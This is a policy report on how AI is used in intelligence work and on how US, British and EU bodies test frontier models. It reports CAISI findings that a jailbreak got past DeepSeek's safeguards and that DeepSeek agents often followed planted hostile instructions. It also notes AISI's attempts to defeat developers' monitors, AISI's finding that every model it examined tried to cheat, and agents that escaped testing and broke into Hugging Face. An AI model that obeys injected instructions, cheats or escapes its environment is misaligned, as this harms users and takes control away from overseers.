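| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between professionals and bots is far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that claim. The best professionals may still be ahead, since four of the ten outranked every bot.

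de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who had doubted in 2025 that models could compete with the best people, now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results point the same way.

These results are good evidence that AI systems are about as accurate as skilled people on short-term public questions, but weaker evidence of their accuracy on slow developments or events with few precedents. For its spring tournament, Metaculus chose 297 questions that would all resolve by the end of May, within five months of the tournament's start.

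### Meeting analytic standards

US intelligence reports must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) introduced after inquiries into earlier failures. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* explains that the directive requires objectivity, political independence, timeliness and good tradecraft, which it divides into nine standards, such as describing how credible the sources are, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternative explanations.

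ODNI's *ICD 203* requires every agency to review its reports against these standards. Under the rating system van Gelder (2019) describes, two people agree on a rating and explain it in writing, and a third checks their work. Agencies could in principle use the same system to grade a model's reports, but none seems to have published such grades.

A 2024 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center examined whether AI could meet the standards and called for an update to clarify who owns the analysis. Air University has since published a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit about how to verify that a model follows the directive.

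Some standards are easier to verify than others. A reviewer can check whether a cited source supports a sentence, but can't tell from a single report whether the model would have reached a different conclusion for a reader with different politics.

### Persuasion in experiments

An advantage of persuasion experiments is that researchers can randomly assign who talks to a model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, in August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a political issue, others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, and a placebo group saw nothing political.

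The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to display, so the researchers based their estimate on an adjusted result from an earlier study.

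Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models less persuasive. A test with only one set of instructions could therefore rank the models wrongly. In the first experiment, no chatbot refused the task.

The effects are large, but a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. A human volunteer who talked to people for as long might also have beaten the advertisement. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so these figures don't show how long the change lasted. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas most people can ignore a stranger online.

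A model can change someone's mind with accurate facts, so a change in belief is not enough to show manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. It covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and some of the decisions people make in it have real stakes. The study extends the tests that Google, which has a formal threshold for manipulation, published for Gemini 3 Pro.

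### Influence campaigns and their reach

Real campaigns have shown much less success. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups. The operators mostly added AI to methods they already used. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write social media posts, automate routine work and polish internal reports.

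One operation spread false claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. OpenAI placed it in Category One of the Breakout Scale, meaning it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading to a wider audience. Most of its posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI also found no meaningful spread from a China-linked operation that tried to exploit American worries about data centres.

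When posts did attract attention, the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than their use of AI, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). This helps reconcile the threat reports with the experiments, because although a chatbot may persuade one in five people who talk to it, a campaign still has to find people willing to engage.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that AI influence campaigns are ineffective, because the company sees only what people do with its own models, and the campaigns that look most like ordinary opinion are the hardest to find. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of influence, since people can read a post and change their minds without responding.

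Refusals offer some protection. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same user also asked for help editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one company's AI, so an operator refused by one model may just take the work to another.

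### What the agencies say

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it. Ellis expects AI to help draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but said that it would not do analysts' thinking for them. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

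This shows that the CIA is willing to use models for reporting, but one report of unknown quality is weak evidence that they do it well. The agency is adopting AI without waiting for certainty. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes its director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to emerging technology doesn't exist. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, warns that US intelligence could become obsolete if it doesn't change.

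British officials have spoken more about adversaries' use of AI. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, warned that people were using AI to "accelerate conflict and drive mistrust". MI6 closely monitors how states and other malicious actors use AI, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026). SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reports that Metreweli also urged developers to open their laboratories to testing.

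Two weeks earlier, Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, listed an "exponential rise" in AI-driven cyberattacks among the threats to Britain. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) gives a more measured forecast that AI will make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. These officials can see secret evidence, so their warnings deserve some weight, but outsiders can't use them to estimate how much a particular model helps attackers.

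### Why the evidence is weaker than for cyber

Success is rarely as clear in intelligence tests as in hacking tasks, because often only the opponent knows the right answer. Lermen and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. They judged that it had found nine of them, but they had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain. An intelligence service that wants to know who secretly owns a tanker fleet may wait years for confirmation, or never get it.

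Researchers mostly use cases with public answers, which may be easier than cases with secret answers. An agency could test a model on old classified cases, but publishing the results might reveal the agency's sources.

Accuracy scores also miss much of the benefit of using models at scale. A model that is slightly worse than a trained analyst at interpreting one person's posts could still be very valuable to a police state, because it can interpret everyone's posts.

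Dangerous abilities are also hard to define, because the same search can be lawful research or surveillance. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for identifying where images were taken, acknowledges this problem in its ethics statement and recommends teaching models when to decline requests for precise locations. But a model usually can't determine who is asking or whether that person's search is legal.

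The rules for government use have also become less specific. In June 2026, the memorandum NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era one whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks for others. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent framework. EPIC is a privacy advocacy group that opposes the change, but without a list of prohibited and restricted uses, evaluators have more difficulty deciding which results should count against a model.

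Some of the evidence on intelligence is better in some respects than the evidence on cyber. The persuasion experiments randomly assigned thousands of people, while RAND's cyber trial had 157 participants, and the forecasting tournaments compare AI with professionals on new questions. But each of these studies measures only one narrow ability. Cyber testers can watch a model carry out a whole attack on a defended network, while no public intelligence test covers the whole process of turning raw, partly deceptive information into a finished report.

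## How the United States government tests models

The US government may have some of the evidence missing from public tests. It now assesses frontier models through two programmes. CAISI, a civilian centre, runs the older one, testing models under agreements with their developers and publishing part of its work. The newer programme is classified and dates from June 2026. It relies mainly on the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks.

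### The civilian centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. An executive order has since renamed AI "super intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. The centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all its published work carries the name CAISI.

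NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for backdoors, which are hidden features that would let an outsider control a system. The list doesn't mention military planning or intelligence analysis, though the centre works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods.

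Besides assessing AI's dangers, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies might buy. According to NIST, it does this under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with the other three, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026.

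The newer agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing can also happen in classified settings, where experts can compare a model's work with secret information. Since the break-ins of July 2026, the centre has published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

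By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. How much work that represents is unclear, because one evaluation could be a few days of automated tests or several months of expert study. NIST's public list of the centre's work includes only about half a dozen evaluations of particular developers' models, so most of the results have stayed with the government and the companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

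In November 2024 the centre's predecessor set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring in experts from other departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Its stated interests included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last phrase is probably the closest a US civilian tester has come to naming military planning as a possible danger. But it could equally refer to weapons design, drones or logistics, and the taskforce doesn't seem to have published any results on it.

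It is unclear whether TRAINS still operates. In its current description of the centre, NIST promises the same kind of cooperation with other departments but doesn't mention the taskforce. The taskforce may have continued quietly, merged into the newer programme or lapsed.

### What CAISI publishes

Most of CAISI's published evaluations concern Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions that testers planted in their tasks.

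DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards without a jailbreak. This makes the jailbreak result less important for assessing danger. The result on planted instructions matters a great deal to anyone considering adopting the model, because an agent that follows an outsider's instructions could give away its user's data.

CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the joint assessment found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or conduct offensive cyber operations.

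In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, identifies one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some people in the administration thought the new programme would give another group work that CAISI was already doing.

On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent Cairncross and the White House science adviser a letter asking them to let CAISI publish its findings where possible. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe models.

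The ban was evidently incomplete, because the assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later. However, NIST lists no comparable report on a new American model since CAISI's predecessor and AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The public can therefore learn more from CAISI about Z.ai's models than about the stronger American ones.

Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. Khanna objected in August that they reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship, though in its AI Action Plan the administration had directed CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. Propaganda and censorship are among the few subjects on which CAISI's work touched influence operations.

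CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. According to Khanna, Collin Burns lost the job of running it after four days in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily. This turnover probably made it harder for CAISI to defend its role while the White House was building a second programme.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

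Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design the new programme. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, share the lead. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult. The programme has four parts:

1. The agencies create a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
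2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The Federal Register text tells the agencies to determine the threshold and just after that gives the director "such a determination", so read literally, it has the director set the threshold. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. Budd's letter treats the threshold as the agencies' joint decision. In practice the NSA probably does most of the work of both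 setting and applying the threshold, because a classified threshold would be hard to apply without knowing how the tests behind it work.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks assessments under the order may still build on CAISI's existing evaluations, but the order doesn't require this.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might wait several more weeks while the partners looked for flaws in their own systems. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order.

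A full 30 days would be much longer than the few days Irregular usually gets, and long enough to repeat attacks on a cyber range many times, but far too short for a human trial like RAND's.

An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May, after the president reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with China. The difference would have been significant for developers because, at the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A longer review would also have delayed defenders' access to new models, which is a drawback if a rival model with similar abilities is about to appear.

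The order bars the government from reading section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing or requiring developers to get permission before they release a model. This limit applies only to section 3, so the government can still act under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its latest models, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports.

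Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at planning an invasion or identifying undercover officers but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

### The framework since August

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had completed it on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The official's statement is the only public evidence that they met the deadline, because the White House did not release the document. The White House also did not disclose the measures it would use or when companies would start taking part, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

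The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well. Rozen (2026) notes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not explain how the government would report the results. If only the developer learns the results, they can influence its release decision but can't help customers or other governments. If the government publishes even a pass or fail, attackers learn which models are worth stealing.

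By late August the NSA seemed to want more than the order provides, which is up to 30 days' access to covered models only. The agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A practical reason to ask for more is that the NSA may not know whether a model is covered until it has tested it.

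The choice of partners may also be less collaborative than the order suggests. In July, before the framework was complete, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Early access lets a bank or software company repair its systems before its competitors can. Officials could therefore use their power to choose partners to reward friends, even if they mostly use it well.

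The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This last point affects Britain, because the US government has asked developers to let it test new models first.

It is hard to judge how well the framework works because the government doesn't appear to have published a list of covered models or the number of reviews it has completed. A developer might delay a model because of a government finding, its own tests or a commercial problem, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

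### Adoption under NSPM-11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on 5 June, deals mainly with the government's own use of AI. It pressed the national security agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and set a 120-day deadline for the standard test methods that were to accompany the planned AI test range.

These methods could give agencies a shared way to test models. The publicly known tests of military planning use different tasks, graders and definitions of a good plan, so nobody can compare the results of the Air Force's DASH trials with scores on MA-Bench. A shared method would let the Army and the CIA, for example, find out whether a model approved by one was also reliable enough for the other.

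The 120 days ended on 3 October. No agency appears to have announced that the methods are ready or that the range has opened, but some of this work may be classified, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the agencies missed the deadline. Without one, outsiders can't check whether the tests came before the adoption they were supposed to inform. The CIA had already produced its first AI-written report two months before the memorandum.

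According to the Congressional Research Service, NSPM-11 also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and research. The NSA has several interests in the same models, because it assesses how dangerous they are, helps protect them from theft and may want to use them.

### One agency as author and judge

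The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director has too much authority, because the director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Without outside experts to check the work, a mistake in the threshold could go unnoticed. Dangerous models would escape review if the threshold were too high, and a small number of specialists would waste time on ordinary models if it were too low.

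The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

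In the NSA's defence, the order requires its director to consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. Few organisations know as much as the NSA about how real attacks succeed, and a committee of less expert agencies might choose a worse threshold. Developers judge their own models against their own thresholds, so an NSA decision at least adds an outside opinion.

The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but its assessors would be less independent than they seem, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A research centre that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to say that a Pentagon agency has set its threshold badly. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, would be a more independent check on the NSA if its leadership were stable and allowed to disagree.

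The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This seems easier to defend than publishing the threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and be able to keep a model secure, and the rule would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Testing by consent

According to the Congressional Research Service, the order could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers might decline because officials may ask them probing questions about how they built a model, and because a government store of sensitive model details would be an attractive target for spies.

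Supporters of a voluntary system can reply that American developers have strong reasons to cooperate, since some want government contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were offering ideas in August to keep federal contracts coming, while members of Congress criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The developers also know that the government can use other powers against them, as Anthropic found in June.

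This reply weakens the claim that the system is voluntary. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted in July that companies were unsure whether they could really refuse, and Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Such an informal system may achieve high participation, but it protects companies less than a law would. A licensing law would normally set criteria and deadlines and allow appeals, whereas a company that agrees to a secret framework under pressure may have no clear way to challenge a decision.

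Pressure also works poorly on developers outside the United States. Z.ai has little reason to give the NSA a month to test its next model before release, so the government has to wait until the model is out. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it before CAISI has finished testing it. CAISI's findings can still help defenders prepare, but they come too late to delay the release and can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

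Another gap is models that a developer keeps for its own use. Developers can ask about models still under development, but the 30 days of access depend on a planned release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research model, so a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the damage.

Congress could make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill that would require evaluation of some AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft that would set rules for security testing of frontier models. Compulsory testing would remove the doubt about whether American developers take part, though it would do little about foreign ones.

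### Secrecy

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in early September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework. The group alleges that the administration could be using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. The allegation is about what secrecy makes possible, and it is hard to prove or disprove while the framework is undisclosed. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unavailable.

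Taylor, who established CAISI's predecessor at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the government should verify powerful models against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Outsiders could then find a broken grader or an impossible task, and developers could see what they were expected to achieve.

The government has good reasons to keep some details of its testing secret. A detailed cyber test can reveal which weaknesses the NSA considers most useful, and developers need to know that their trade secrets are safe. A classified test that no developer has seen could also stay useful longer than public benchmarks like ExploitBench.

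These reasons apply mainly to the test questions, the detailed results and the developers' secrets. They don't explain why the government can't publish the programme's rules, such as how a developer applies, who can take part, how long a review lasts and whether there is any appeal. AISI has published the design, success rates and known faults of its Zero Energy range without giving attackers a route through it. CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that the US government can also publish useful cyber findings.

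The centre is asking for comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST SP 2400-801. An earlier NIST paper argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. These publications may help other testers avoid the mistakes that small samples and missing comparison groups have caused. But unless the classified programme discloses its methods, outsiders cannot tell whether it follows the same advice.

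## Testing in Britain and the European Union

Much of what the public knows from government tests of new American models comes from Britain. AISI published its Zero Energy results, for example, while the classified US programme has kept its findings secret. But AISI depends on American developers to share their models, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked them to wait before doing so. The European Union can demand access under its AI Act, but it does not appear to have published an evaluation of any frontier model.

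### How AISI gets models

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as a research body inside its technology department. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can't order a developer to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. The leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

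AISI needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model, or a closed model with its safeguards off. It can download open-weight models without asking anyone. It can also use released closed models as any customer would, but their safeguards would block many cyber tests.

That help has grown since 2024, when AISI and its US counterpart agreed to test models together and examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI has also tried to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models.

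AISI works closely with the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy and has worked with AISI on how defenders can use frontier models and how outsiders should report weaknesses in safeguards. Because the NCSC deals with real attacks, it can presumably tell AISI which simulated networks are realistic.

Voluntary access gives developers some influence over what AISI publishes, because a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. AISI has still published unwelcome findings, such as its July report that every model it examined had tried to cheat, but outsiders can't tell what it has left out.

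AISI's published work covers cyber, chemical and biological risks, persuasion and misbehaving models, but includes no evaluation of military planning or intelligence analysis. Its persuasion studies come closest, since they are relevant to influence operations.

### The dispute over who tests first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

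A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic had already released at least one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to its first users without giving it to AISI. The company announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model.

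AISI may have missed the chance to test three more models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The evidence for these is weaker because neither company confirmed withholding them. AISI could have tested them after release, but people would already have been using the models by the time it found any serious flaw.

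The White House had a reasonable argument for testing first. A model that can find unknown flaws in American government software is a risk to that software, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and AISI had been testing similar models for two years. The two governments could also test at the same time. If AISI had to wait, a developer had a model ready six weeks before launch, and the US government used the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, AISI would have only 12 days left.

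On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says that it covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers can now give Britain early access without angering the administration. Neither article says whether US agencies still get each model first.

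AISI has since regained access to models from at least one developer. OpenAI gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy tests. It is less clear what Anthropic has shared.

### British plans

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham will host the group's summit in Manchester that November.

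Two of the four principles in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) are about assessment. Under these principles, developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

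These principles don't specify how thorough an independent check must be, so it could count if an expert only reads a company's safety documents or if one spends a month attacking its unreleased model. The announcement also doesn't specify which country's experts should go first. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to developers and other countries, but developers can turn it down.

Britain has no law that would help AISI obtain a model. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. The government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports could improve the evidence on how attackers use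 AI. But the bill would not give AISI access to models, because its duties fall on organisations that might be attacked.

AISI may get more money from the Budget, which provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government didn't say in its announcement how much of this would go to testing.

### What the EU can demand

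The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate such models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists offensive cyber capability among these risks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers can use a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a model is a cyber risk if it could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for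 unskilled people. The code also covers manipulation, which probably helps explain why OpenAI restored that subject in the framework it wrote for legal compliance.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now act in stages:

1. It requests documents and other information from a developer.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access.
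3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The second stage takes skilled people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The office also has an outside panel of 60 experts, who can warn it about systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models. In October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control.

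The Commission also plans to test AI adoption. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, promised in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* a secure platform by the end of 2026 for assessing how fields such as energy, finance and health can safely use AI for cyber defence.

### What the military exclusion leaves out

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. National security is the responsibility of the member states under the treaties, and their governments did not want the Commission inspecting their armed forces.

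The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a general-purpose model sold to the public, even if an army also buys it, but not a planning tool that the company builds from that model for one country's army. The developer would still have to assess the original model's cyber risks, but nobody would have to show the Commission that the planning tool gives sound advice or detects an outdated target list. National defence ministries may run such tests under their own rules, probably in secret.

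Removing the exclusion would fill only part of the gap, because the Commission's list of systemic risks includes neither military planning nor intelligence analysis. A developer could decide that its model's planning ability threatened public security and assess it on those grounds, but few are likely to without a named category or an accepted test. The Act therefore helps most in cyber, the field that already has the best evidence, and to a lesser extent in influence operations.

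### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is still at the first stage. In August it demanded information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which did not name the companies. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

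OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

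An investigation would first have to establish that the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's reporting on the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to call an escaped agent a product in service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

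Scannell's reading of the wording seems stronger than the Commission's. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these break-ins. Oddly, though, this reading would give more legal duties to a company that carefully arranged a trial outside the laboratory than to one whose agents got out by accident.

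Another approach, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This looks more promising because the Commission would not have to argue that an escaped agent was a product. Under the Act's preamble, developers are also expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the argument is weaker for a model the developer never intended to sell, such as OpenAI's unreleased research model.

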